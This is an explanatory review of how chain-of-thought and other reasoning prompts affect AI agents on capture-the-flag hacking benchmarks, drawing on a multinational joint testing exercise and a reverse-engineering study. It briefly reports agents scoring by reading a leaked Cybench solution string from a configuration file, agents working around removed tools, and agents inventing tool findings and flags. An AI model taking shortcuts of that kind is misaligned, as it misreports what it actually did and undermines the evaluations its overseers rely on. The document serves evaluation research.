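# Chain-of-thought prompting in capture-the-flag tests of AI agents: effects on success and failure

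## Capture-the-flag agents, reasoning prompts and kinds of failure

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle whose answer is a hidden string, the flag. The solver has to recover the flag from material such as an encrypted message, a compiled program or a small website with a deliberate flaw. Hackers have competed at these puzzles since the 1990s, and universities use them for teaching. AI researchers adopted them partly because a program can easily mark an answer by comparing the submitted string with the stored one.

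The agents under test are language models run in a loop, in which the model issues a command, receives the output and chooses its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools, memory and flag checker and sets the limits. Testers also write a prompt, and many include a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering or acting.

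Testers vary that instruction to learn how much a score depends on the prompt. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that a poor prompt failed to bring it out. For this reason, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, list the system prompt as a known confound. They gave all ten models the same prompt, which helps in ranking them but doesn't show how any of them would have scored with a different one. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reached 95% on a benchmark where two earlier teams had reported 29% and 40%, and concluded that earlier tests had missed much of what models could do. They may be right, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of a prompt, because they also used newer models and gave their agents more tools, turns and attempts.

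### The agent loop

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three steps, which repeat at every turn t:

- Act: (rₜ, aₜ) = Act(mₜ). The model reads its memory mₜ and writes a response rₜ, which contains an action aₜ, usually a shell command.
- Execute: (sₜ, oₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The harness runs the command. The environment moves from state sₜ₋₁ to state sₜ and returns an observation oₜ, the command's output.
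- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The harness adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next turn.

The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

In an invented and very easy challenge, a gardener has hidden a two-word password in a folder. On the first turn, the agent lists the folder and sees two files, a note and a diary. On the second, it reads the note, which gives the first word, "copper", and the location of the second, the diary entry for the day it rained. On the third, it searches the diary for rain and finds an entry that ends with "kettle". On the fourth, it submits "copper kettle", and the checker accepts it.

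Under an action-only prompt, the agent returns only commands. Its record of the run holds four actions and the output of the first three. Under a step-by-step prompt, the agent can take the same actions, but it writes a sentence or two before each. Before searching the diary, for instance, it might write that it has half the password and must keep "copper" for later. That sentence is part of rₜ, so the update step adds it to the memory, and the model reads it when choosing its next command. This can help the agent remember a partial answer, but if the agent wrongly writes that the line about rain is a joke, that mistake enters the memory too. Each sentence also uses tokens, the chunks of text by which providers measure and bill a model's input and output.

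### Three benchmarks

Three collections of challenges recur in this research.

In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built InterCode-CTF from 100 tasks on picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. Zhang and colleagues report that the benchmark's makers spent an average of 3.5 minutes on each task.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, in six categories that include cryptography, reverse engineering and web security. The challenges are written for university students, and the hardest come from the final rounds.

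Cybench contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The fastest human team's time on each task, called the first-solve time, ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

All three are now old for this field. By December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues had solved 81 of the 85 InterCode-CTF tasks they judged usable. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were rapidly outpacing tests built on staged hacking challenges. This matters for comparing prompts because if an agent solves nearly everything, or nearly nothing, its score leaves little room to show the effect of a better prompt.

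### Several treatments under one name

Chain-of-thought prompting began with questions that need no tools. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models worked examples that spelled out the intermediate steps, and large models then answered more arithmetic and commonsense questions correctly. Later that year, Shunyu Yao and colleagues combined written reasoning with actions in a format they named ReAct. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes ReAct as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation, unlike single-pass prompting, where all the reasoning has to come before any action. This difference matters a lot for a CTF agent because much of what it needs to know is in the output of commands it hasn't run yet.

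"Chain of thought" can refer to any of at least five forms of written reasoning that researchers now test. The simplest form adds a sentence or two to the agent's prompt and changes nothing else.

Zhang and colleagues required every response to include five fields: Reflection, Plan and Status, Thought, Log, and Action. Their harness kept only the original prompt and the last three responses and outputs in memory, while the plan and log held a running account of everything older. In one arm of the study, the agent filled in only the Action field, so it lost its notes as well as its reasoning.

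In ReAct, the model is prompted to write a thought before each action. Yang and colleagues compared it with a plainer loop, which they named Try Again, on shell and database tasks. Both had at most ten turns. The Try Again loop stopped automatically as soon as the result was correct, whereas the ReAct agent had to judge when it was done. The two setups therefore differ in whether the agent must judge its own success, as well as in whether it writes out its thoughts.

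Other agents write a plan and then carry it out, as in Plan & Solve. Turtayev and colleagues later added a planning step to a ReAct agent. At the same time, they raised the turn limit from 10 to 30 and used a different model, OpenAI's o1-preview, for the planning.

In the fifth form, the model gets no feedback. In *ReCAP* (2025), a study of planning agents outside security, the chain-of-thought baseline reasons once and outputs its whole sequence of actions without seeing any results. The study's "Act" baseline is an action-only prompt made by removing the thoughts from ReAct. Labels aren't consistent across papers, though. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses "zero-shot" for a baseline similar to *ReCAP*'s chain-of-thought one, in which the model writes one short thought and takes one action without feedback.

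The CTF studies also use two other formats, Reflexion and ledgers. In Reflexion (2023), the agent writes a critique of a failed attempt and uses it in the next. A ledger is a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared ledger, ReAct and Reflexion prompts with an unchanged "vanilla" prompt, keeping the harness and tools fixed. Some studies change more than the prompt. In *Turbo Harness* (2026), which is not about security, the ReAct agent also received worked demonstrations, and the reflection agent got a second run whenever the first fell short, with the better of the two counted.

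The table lists what changes besides the reasoning when a study moves from its plainer agent to each of these treatments.

| Treatment | Tokens | Turns and attempts | Memory | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | More per turn | Same limit | Includes the reasoning, if the harness keeps it | Same |
| Required fields (Zhang and colleagues) | More per turn | Same limit | Plan and log outlast the three-turn window | Same |
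| ReAct (Yang and colleagues) | More per turn | Same limit; agent decides when to stop | Includes the thoughts | No automatic stop at a correct result |
| Plan added to ReAct (Turtayev and colleagues) | Extra call to a second model | 30 turns, up from 10 | Includes the plan | Same |
| Single pass (*ReCAP*) | One response | One | No record of results | None |
| Reflection and retry (*Turbo Harness*) | Up to a second run | Up to two attempts, better one counts | Critique of the first attempt | Outcome of the first attempt |

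Only the added instruction comes close to changing just the wording, and even then the longer responses use up a token budget sooner. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much some models reason internally, is separate from all of these.

### Counting successes

The simplest score is the solve rate, the share of challenges or runs in which the agent submitted the correct flag. But Turtayev and colleagues found that an agent could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another with identical settings. Many testers therefore allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts.

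If an agent has the same chance p of solving a challenge on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 20%, five attempts give 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When testers have recorded n attempts, c of them successful, they usually estimate this chance as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

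Shao and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts, so their solve rate is a pass@5. The number of attempts can change a score substantially. In tests by Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten, using the same agent design. A study that gives a reflecting agent two attempts and its rival one therefore can't attribute the difference in their scores to reflection. *ReCAP* left Reflexion out of its comparison because its own tests allowed only one attempt.

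Partial credit addresses the opposite problem, when challenges are so hard that every agent scores zero. Cybench breaks its tasks into subtasks, each a question with its own answer, and can report the fraction an agent gets right. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took checkpoints from published solutions, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the target machine. In preliminary testing, no agent captured the final flag on any of their ten core challenges. The ten models in the main test scored from 5% to 35% on checkpoints, a spread that a count of final flags could easily have missed. Partial credit does require more judgement, because somebody has to choose the checkpoints and a person or model has to decide whether a run reached them.

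A correct flag can also mislead, because the agent may not have solved the challenge. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. The checker would accept such a flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises the same concern about training data for security agents, since developers who keep every run that ended in the right flag haven't checked how the agent got it.

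### How runs fail

Six kinds of failure turn up again and again in the published studies.

- The agent gives up. Shao and colleagues supplied a command for doing so, and put 53% of Claude 3's failures down to giving up or returning no answer.
- The agent repeats commands that have already failed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw this often, along with agents that kept starting over. Most progress came in the first 20 of a possible 60 steps.
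- The agent submits a wrong or invented flag. When stuck, an agent that Turtayev and colleagues had built on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes offered flags for unrelated tasks. They suspected contamination, the presence of a benchmark's challenges or solutions in a model's training data, but could not settle the matter.
- The agent writes a malformed tool call, one that the harness can't run as intended. In one Cybench run GPT-4o left off a required newline character and took eight more turns to supply it.
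- The run exhausts its budget of turns, tokens, time or money. GPT-3.5 hit its token limit in 25% of its failures on NYU CTF Bench, against 5% for GPT-4, which could take in longer texts.
- The model refuses on ethical grounds. Shao and colleagues saw no refusals at all. Zhang and colleagues met some in early trials and reworded their prompt, after which only two Claude models refused, and rarely.

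Some of these are exit reasons, which are logged events that ended the run, such as a spent budget, a turn limit or a decision to give up. An exit reason is easy to record but may not explain why the agent failed. Suppose the gardener's agent never understands that the password has two words. It might submit "copper" and fail with a wrong flag, reread the same note until its turns run out, or give up. The log would show a different ending in each case, even though the same misunderstanding caused all three. A prompt that makes agents more persistent could cause many runs to end with a spent budget instead of giving up, without solving any more tasks.

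Benkraouda and colleagues examined 852 failed runs on reverse-engineering challenges, where the agent has to work out what a compiled program does. Half the runs ended when the budget ran out, and a quarter ended when the agent gave up. Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because a larger budget turned few of the failures into solves. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of 28 challenges on which it had run out of budget, and GPT-5 solved 10% of 29. The Codex model, which gave up in nearly all its failures, solved 15% of 47 when a changed setting made it persist. These samples are small, and the true effect may be smaller still, because a second try under the old settings would probably have solved a few of the same challenges by luck.

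## The international joint test of step-by-step prompts on Cybench

In 2025, public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint test of AI agents in which they changed one setting at a time, including the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the cybersecurity part, which used CTF challenges, and Singapore led a separate part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

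The participants belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in 2024 and formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Their main focus in testing agents was "improving testing methods, not ranking models", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

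The Network's earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the cybersecurity part of this exercise, though, most of the changes tested had little measurable effect on solve rates, which Seah and colleagues call somewhat unexpected.

### One change at a time

Three members of the network ran the agents, namely UK AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office's role. The three members tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F. Because the models are anonymous, readers can't look up whether either one reasons internally before it answers. Such reasoning might make an instruction to reason redundant.

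The agents worked on all 40 Cybench tasks, in a version built by CAISI, and on 79 tasks from InterCode-CTF. In each setting, each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 400 runs on Cybench and 790 on InterCode-CTF. The agents could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and had tools for running shell commands and Python code.

| Factor | Usual setting | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
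| Prompt | Baseline | Two variants that ask for more reasoning |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 |
| Tools | Shell and Python | Python tool removed; shell tools removed |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million, with other limits simulated |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers, estimated from the runs |

Seah and colleagues wrote several prompts, tried them first on Model E and kept two for the full comparison, without explaining how they chose. The first, called the reasoning variant here, adds chain-of-thought instructions to the baseline prompt. The second, called the worked-example variant here, asks for step-by-step reasoning and includes one worked example. Their own names for the two are inconsistent. The list of settings uses "additional reasoning instructions" and "reasoning step-by-step" and doesn't mention an example, but a chart of the results labels the second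 variant "one-shot learning", and "one-shot" is the usual term for a prompt with a single example.

Only the reasoning variant tests the instruction to reason by itself. The worked-example variant also adds an example, so if an agent does worse with it, the example may be the cause. For instance, the agent might copy the example's approach when the task calls for a different one.

Even the joint exercise probably compared some written reasoning with more of it, so it can't show what happens when an agent goes from none to some. Seah and colleagues measured how often the agents' successive reasoning steps repeated each other in baseline runs, which means the agents were already writing out reasoning in those runs. Step-by-step instructions are also common in ordinary test software. For example, the default prompt in UK AISI's public version of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues asks the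 model to reason step by step about each action.

The prompt variants ran at a temperature of 1.0, while the main baseline ran at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next token is, so a direct comparison could not have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the extra randomness. According to a footnote, the testers instead compared the variants with a second baseline run at 1.0. The comparison is therefore fair, but it describes agents at a temperature of 1.0. A prompt might have a different effect at 0.7, and the exercise did not test the variants at that setting.

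### Solve rates under the three prompts

Wherever Seah and colleagues report an average solve rate, neither variant raised it for either model on either benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline | Reasoning variant | Worked-example variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, InterCode-CTF | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F, InterCode-CTF | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
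| Model F, Cybench | 8.2% | Average not given | 7.7% |

On Cybench, these percentages represent very few solves. Model E's 10.5% is 42 successful runs out of 400, and its 9.0% is 36. A difference of six runs could easily be due to chance. On InterCode-CTF, Model E went from about 533 solves out of 790 to about 490 under the reasoning variant, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

The spread between repeated rounds, each a single attempt at every task in the benchmark, gives a rough idea of the noise. Model E's solve rate on InterCode-CTF had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between rounds under the reasoning variant. Averaging over ten rounds divides this by √10, to about 1.4 points. If the baseline rounds varied as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2 points. The observed drop of 5.5 points is more than two and a half times that.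 Model F's standard deviation under the worked-example variant was 5.5 points, and by the same arithmetic its drop of 5.7 points is a little over twice the standard error. Its drop of 0.9 points under the reasoning variant is well within the noise, as are all the changes on Cybench.

This calculation covers only the chance variation from rerunning the same 79 tasks. It leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks, which matters for predicting how a prompt would do on other challenges. It also doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons, and the largest of seven differences will tend to look impressive.

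To deal with these problems, the Network used a statistical method that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed at UK AISI. The method fits one model to all the results at once. In the version that fitted the joint exercise best, the number of successes in a set of attempts at a task depends on a success probability p, and p depends on a sum of effects:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = task difficulty + model + prompt + tools + tokens + temperature + (model × temperature)

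The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It can take any value, so effects can be added without pushing p below 0 or above 1. The last term on the right lets temperature affect the two models differently. The statistical model also allows the number of successes on a task to vary more than it would if each attempt were a toss of the same biased coin.

The method is called hierarchical because it accounts for how attempts are grouped into tasks, and tasks into benchmarks. Ten attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at ten different tasks, because an agent will tend to fail a hard task every time. The method estimates each task's difficulty partly from that task's own results and partly from the rest of its benchmark, which is known as partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues argue that analyses that ignore this grouping exaggerate effects and produce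 overconfident conclusions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) supports their argument with tests on question-and-answer and agent benchmarks, in which methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could lead testers to see differences between models that didn't exist.

With this method, Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompt. They judged each effect by its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true effect with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.

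That result is weaker than it may sound. The equation has one term for the prompt, shared by both models and both benchmarks. If the worked example hurt Model F's performance on InterCode-CTF and had no effect elsewhere, the equation would average that harm over all four combinations, and the estimated effect would be small. The equation also compares each setting with average performance across the whole exercise, whereas a reader of the table would want a comparison with the baseline at a temperature of 1.0. A credible interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the prompts are equivalent either. Luettgau and colleagues describe how their method can support a claim of equivalence, but Seah and colleagues don't make one.

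In their separate analysis of prompts, they make a stronger claim in the other direction, concluding that the baseline gave the highest accuracy and that structured prompts reduced performance. The averages support this conclusion for these tasks, but the hierarchical analysis gives little reason to expect the same loss on others. Neither analysis found any benefit from asking for more reasoning.

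Seah and colleagues also write that prompts had a stronger effect on InterCode-CTF, probably because of task complexity. A simpler explanation is that an agent that solves a tenth of Cybench can't lose many percentage points. Under the reasoning variant, Model E lost 8% of its InterCode-CTF solves and 14% of its Cybench solves, so the relative drop was larger on Cybench, although it rests on only six runs.

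The testers acknowledge that their intervals stay wide despite the ten attempts, especially when the results are split by prompt, temperature or tool. They had time for only two prompt variants because the models took so long to work through the tasks. Both models look weak by later standards. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% and GPT-5.1 90% of the 78 tasks in UK AISI's public version of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

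### The prompt compared with other settings

The choice of benchmark affected results far more than any change the testers made to the agents. On the log-odds scale of the equation above, Model E's baseline results on InterCode-CTF and Cybench differ by about 2.9, while its largest drop from a change of prompt is about 0.24. Model E tended to do better than Model F, but this difference was less clear because their credible intervals overlapped slightly.

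Among the settings that the testers varied, only temperature had a significant effect, and only for one model. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode-CTF fell by about 39%, compared with 8% under the reasoning variant. Model F's score hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that other sampling settings explain the difference. Model F chose each token from among the 64 most likely candidates, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such restrictions, so a higher temperature made it more likely to pick an unlikely token. If they are right, the difference comes from the testers' settings and may have little to do with the models themselves.

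Their list of key findings reverses this, describing Model F as sensitive to temperature and Model E as largely unaffected, and UK AISI repeats the reversal in its public summary. The hierarchical analysis, the chart of solve rates by temperature and the count of tool calls all indicate that Model E was the sensitive one, so the list probably swaps the two names. Seah and colleagues are less clear about where Model E's decline begins. They place its best results around 0.85 and 1.0 but also write that it declined above 0.85. The temperature used for the prompt comparison could therefore have been close to Model E's best or slightly past it.

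Removing a tool had no significant effect in the hierarchical analysis. The testers removed either the Python tool or the shell tools from the harness, but they left both programs installed on the machine, and the prompt still told the agent that the tools were available. The agents usually worked around the missing tool, for example by starting Python from the shell or by running shell commands from inside a Python script. They used many more tokens, and Model E's solve rate fell most when it lost the shell tools. Because the agents could replace a missing tool so easily, losing it did not limit them much, and Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests remove the underlying programs as well.

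Doubling the token limit had almost no benefit, even though Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, against 19% for Model F. To estimate the effect of smaller limits, the analysts went back to the completed runs and counted a success only if the agent had finished within a given number of tokens. For both models, returns began to diminish before one million tokens. This simulation assumes that an agent would act the same way under a tighter limit, which seems reasonable if the agent doesn't know how many tokens it has left. Model F was not run on Cybench at the doubled limit of five million tokens, so the effect of doubling is untested in that case.

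A shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain Model E's lower scores under the two variants. Longer reasoning might have made Model E use up its token budget sooner, but under the baseline prompt it solved hardly any more tasks when given extra tokens.

Seah and colleagues reported that the uncertainty in the solve rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Single runs depended heavily on chance. On InterCode-CTF, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and Model F did so on 45. With one attempt per task, a comparison of two prompts could have favoured either one.

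### How the analysts labelled behaviour

Members in Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU's AI Office divided the transcript analysis. They used several methods, and their labels vary in reliability.

Some labels come from fixed rules. The analysts counted an action as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments three or more turns in a row. They called reasoning stagnant if two successive steps were more than 75% similar by the Jaccard measure, which is the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, "search the diary for rain" and "search the diary for rain again" share five of six distinct words, or 83%, so the rule would flag them. Anyone can check such a rule, but it will miss an agent that rewords the same bad plan.

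The analysts searched the transcripts for phrases such as "service unavailable" and "timeout" to find machine faults. They also used a language model as a judge to label invented solutions, repeated actions, fixation on one approach and wavering between approaches, but had time to run it only on the baseline runs on InterCode-CTF. The judge model found repetition, fixation and wavering far more often on hard tasks, those with an average solve rate below 50%.

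Seah and colleagues compared task abandonment, hallucination and task adherence (following instructions and keeping to the task) across prompts. They combined automatic detection with two looser methods: word clouds, which show the most frequent words in the largest type, and reading transcripts by hand to pick out telling phrases. They don't report how often two people labelling the same run agreed. In the Singapore-led part of the exercise, people did check the judge models' verdicts on safety, and the two models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI.

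### Changes in behaviour

The table gives the results for each prompt. Abandonment and adherence are shares of failed runs.

| Behaviour | Baseline | Reasoning variant | Worked-example variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F abandons the task | About 40% | 30–33% | 27–43% |
| Model E abandons the task | Under 10% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Model F keeps to the task | 20–45% | About 40% on Cybench | 20–45% |
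| Model E keeps to the task | 50–70% | 100% on Cybench | 50–70% |
| Hallucination, average of both models | 71.1% | 67.8% | 74.3% |
| Model E's messages per solved run | 15.9 | 19.1 | 19.2 |

The most interesting change was in how often agents abandoned runs. A run counted as abandoned if the agent used the command for giving up or stated that it could not go on. On both benchmarks, Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs under the baseline prompt and 30% to 33% under the reasoning variant. With about 350 failed runs on each benchmark, this drop is probably more than chance, but each task was run ten times, so a few tasks could account for much of it. Under the worked-example variant, the share ranged from 27% to 43%, so there was no consistent improvement. Model E seldom gave up under any prompt.

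The reasoning variant seems to have made Model F a little more persistent, but it did not raise the model's solve rate on InterCode-CTF, which went from 56.5% to 55.6%. Most of the runs that Model F no longer abandoned failed in some other way.

Model E was more persistent than Model F throughout, but much of its persistence was wasted. Its reasoning stagnated in 55.3% of baseline runs, compared with 3.6% for Model F, and it repeated actions in 28.9%, compared with 12.4%. Seah and colleagues give an example of stagnant reasoning in which an agent announces that it is giving up because the system doesn't respond to its tool calls. It tries unsuccessfully to call the command for giving up, then makes the same announcement on the next turn. An exit reason would not reveal this behavior, because such a run continues until it reaches a limit.

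In the runs it solved, Model E sent about 19 messages under both variants instead of 16, while Model F sent between 10 and 11 whatever the prompt. The reasoning variant made Model F faster and Model E slower. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model F benefits from structured prompts, but the benefit is only in speed and persistence, and its average solve rate was no higher.

Failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, averaging 133 to 137 messages against 28 to 32 across the three prompts, and the choice of prompt hardly affected this pattern. Many successes came early, and agents that struggled tended to do so for a long time.

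Under the reasoning variant, Model E received the adherence label in all of its roughly 364 failed Cybench runs, up from 50–70% under the baseline. This increase may reflect a change in how Model E wrote more than a change in what it did. Seah and colleagues treat frequent use of words such as "step", "analyse" and "ensure" as one sign that an agent is still following its instructions, and a prompt that asks for reasoning in steps will naturally produce many sentences containing "step".

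In this exercise, hallucination meant giving incorrect, misleading or unjustified information. Model E once described the findings of an image-analysis program that wasn't installed. Model F submitted guessed flags as long shots. The label is so broad that, on average, it applied to 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones. A successful run could well get the label if the agent guessed wrong early on and then found the right answer.

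The averages for each prompt differ by only a few points, and Seah and colleagues appear to have calculated them by averaging the rates for successful and failed runs as if there were equally many of each. On Cybench, more than 90% of runs failed, and nearly all failed runs had the hallucination label, so the overall rate should be well above 80%, but the reported figure is 70%. A three-point difference between two such averages can't show that either variant made agents more or less truthful, and Seah and colleagues describe the prompt's effect on hallucination as limited.

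The effect of step-by-step instructions on other behaviours, such as malformed tool calls, is unknown because these were measured only under the baseline prompt or at different temperatures. More than half the tool calls produced an error in 6.3% of Model F's runs and 2.8% of Model E's. In 33% of its runs, Model F called a tool that didn't exist, usually one it named "unknown". Model E did so in only 2% of its runs, using names such as "boring" and "person in charge".

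The same gap affects the choice of approaches, where one might most expect written reasoning to help. The analysts wanted to know whether agents tried several approaches and whether they favoured implausible ones. They used the number of distinct tool messages to measure diversity and the number of redundant ones to measure unproductive search. Neither count can distinguish a sensible idea from an implausible one. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E produced about 142% more distinct messages but solved fewer tasks. Seah and colleagues did not count distinct messages for the three prompts.

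### Faults in the test machines

The agents worked inside virtual machines, simulated computers that keep their commands away from real systems. Faults in these machines or in the tasks may have caused some of the agents' failures. The phrase search found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode-CTF runs and 13% of Model E's.

Both models failed task 7 in all ten attempts. In the run that the analysts examined, the agent could not reach the website to download a file. A person opened the same file in an ordinary browser, so the restriction lay in the test machine. Task 7 is one of 22 tasks that UK AISI's public version of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues leaves out because they need internet access. The instructions for task 79 named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts.

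The two percentages are only rough estimates of the damage. Both models used the same kind of machine, so the gap between 40% and 13% must come partly from what the agents tried to do or what they wrote. Some of the search phrases are also ambiguous. A "timeout" can mean that a service was down or that the agent started a hopelessly slow calculation. Separately, the judge model flagged a missing, corrupted or wrongly formatted file in about half of all runs. It flagged failures to reach the internet in nearly every hard task and very few easy ones. Missing programs usually appeared alongside these failures, perhaps because agents tried to install the programs and could not download them.

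Seah and colleagues say that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways and that more capable models would probably have solved them. This is plausible for the task with the misnamed file, which an agent could find by listing the folder, but less so for a task whose essential file the agent cannot access.

Faulty tasks affect comparisons of the prompts' solve rates less than comparisons of their behaviour labels. Every prompt faced the same tasks, so a broken task lowers all the scores. Suppose 8 of the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks were impossible. A prompt that raised an agent's solve rate by 5 points on the other tasks would still raise its overall rate by about 4.5 points. But the 8 impossible tasks would account for 80 of Model F's roughly 344 failed runs under the baseline prompt, so giving up would have been sensible in nearly a quarter of the runs used to measure abandonment.

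The authors advise testers to examine environments, tasks and transcripts to confirm that success was possible, and to consider leaving out tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of a fault. For some benchmarks, a program can do part of this work. UK AISI's public version of Cybench, which the joint exercise did not use, includes a check that runs stored solutions to the challenges, so testers can find a broken task before an agent attempts it ten times.

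## Four prompting strategies compared on reverse-engineering challenges

The joint exercise found no gain from asking agents for more reasoning. By contrast, *Reveree*, a study of reverse engineering that Benkraouda and colleagues reported in September 2026, found that two prompts specifying a particular pattern of reasoning raised solve rates on the harder challenges, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the model.

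The study used 88 challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. Nine models tried them with a standard prompt, and four of these (Claude Opus 4.7, Codex, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4) also tried them with three other prompts. Each model made one attempt per challenge with each prompt.

### Four prompts in one harness

Every run used D-CIPHER, a harness that divides the work among several agents. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that decides on the strategy and assigns single tasks to executors, which run the commands and return a summary. Each new executor starts with an empty history, and its only information about earlier work comes from the planner. By default, a run ends when the planner submits the correct flag, gives up or reaches 30 rounds, or when the agents' combined spending reaches $3.

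The four conditions differed only in the prompt: D-CIPHER's own (vanilla), a ledger, ReAct or Reflexion. With the ledger prompt, the planner is supposed to keep a list of facts and hypotheses, but the harness doesn't check whether it does.

None of the four strategies is just an instruction to think step by step, and even vanilla includes a request for reasoning. Benkraouda and colleagues describe vanilla as imposing no reasoning format. But according to Udeshi and colleagues, D-CIPHER follows ReAct in telling the model to reason about each action, and its standard planner template asks for a step-by-step plan. The study therefore compares prompts that request some reasoning with prompts that request it in a stricter or longer form, much as the joint exercise did.

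A test of Reflexion may be unfair if the agent cannot start over, because the original method depends on doing so. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested the method on simulated household tasks. When the agent got stuck, it wrote a critique, the harness reset the environment, and the agent tried again with the critique in memory. It completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The ReAct agent used for comparison could also start over, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials.

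Benkraouda and colleagues almost certainly gave Reflexion no extra attempt of this kind. They report one run for each combination of model, prompt and challenge, and state that only the prompt differed. In D-CIPHER a wrong flag doesn't end the run, so an agent can submit one, write its critique and continue within the same budget. However, they don't say what counts as a failed attempt that requires a critique, and an agent that never submits a flag may rarely reflect. Their Reflexion is best understood as self-criticism within a single run, a weaker treatment than the one Shinn and colleagues tested.

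### Solve rates

| Model and benchmark | Vanilla | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, NYU | 48.3% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Codex, NYU | 27.6% | 31.0% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5, NYU | 39.0% | 33.9% | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4, NYU | 33.9% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, picoCTF | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Codex, picoCTF | 81.5% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
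| GPT-5, picoCTF | 88.9% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4, picoCTF | 81.5% | 85.2% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The prompt made almost no difference on picoCTF. Averaged over the four models, solve rates ranged from 85.2% for ReAct and Reflexion to 88.0% for the ledger, a gap of three solves in 108 runs. The agents had little room to improve, and the models may have reproduced some of the flags from their training data.

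On the NYU challenges, ReAct had the highest average solve rate, at 44.6%, followed by Reflexion at 41.8%, vanilla at 37.2% and the ledger at 36.8%. The effects differed greatly between models. ReAct raised GPT-5.4's solve rate by about 12 percentage points and Opus 4.7's by less than two. The ledger and Reflexion helped Opus equally, but the ledger lowered the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

Benkraouda and colleagues write that models other than Opus improved on vanilla prompting by between 19% and 35% in relative terms. GPT-5.4's solve rate rose from 33.9% to 45.8%, a relative gain of 35%, or about 12 percentage points. GPT-5's relative gain of 19% is a little under eight percentage points.

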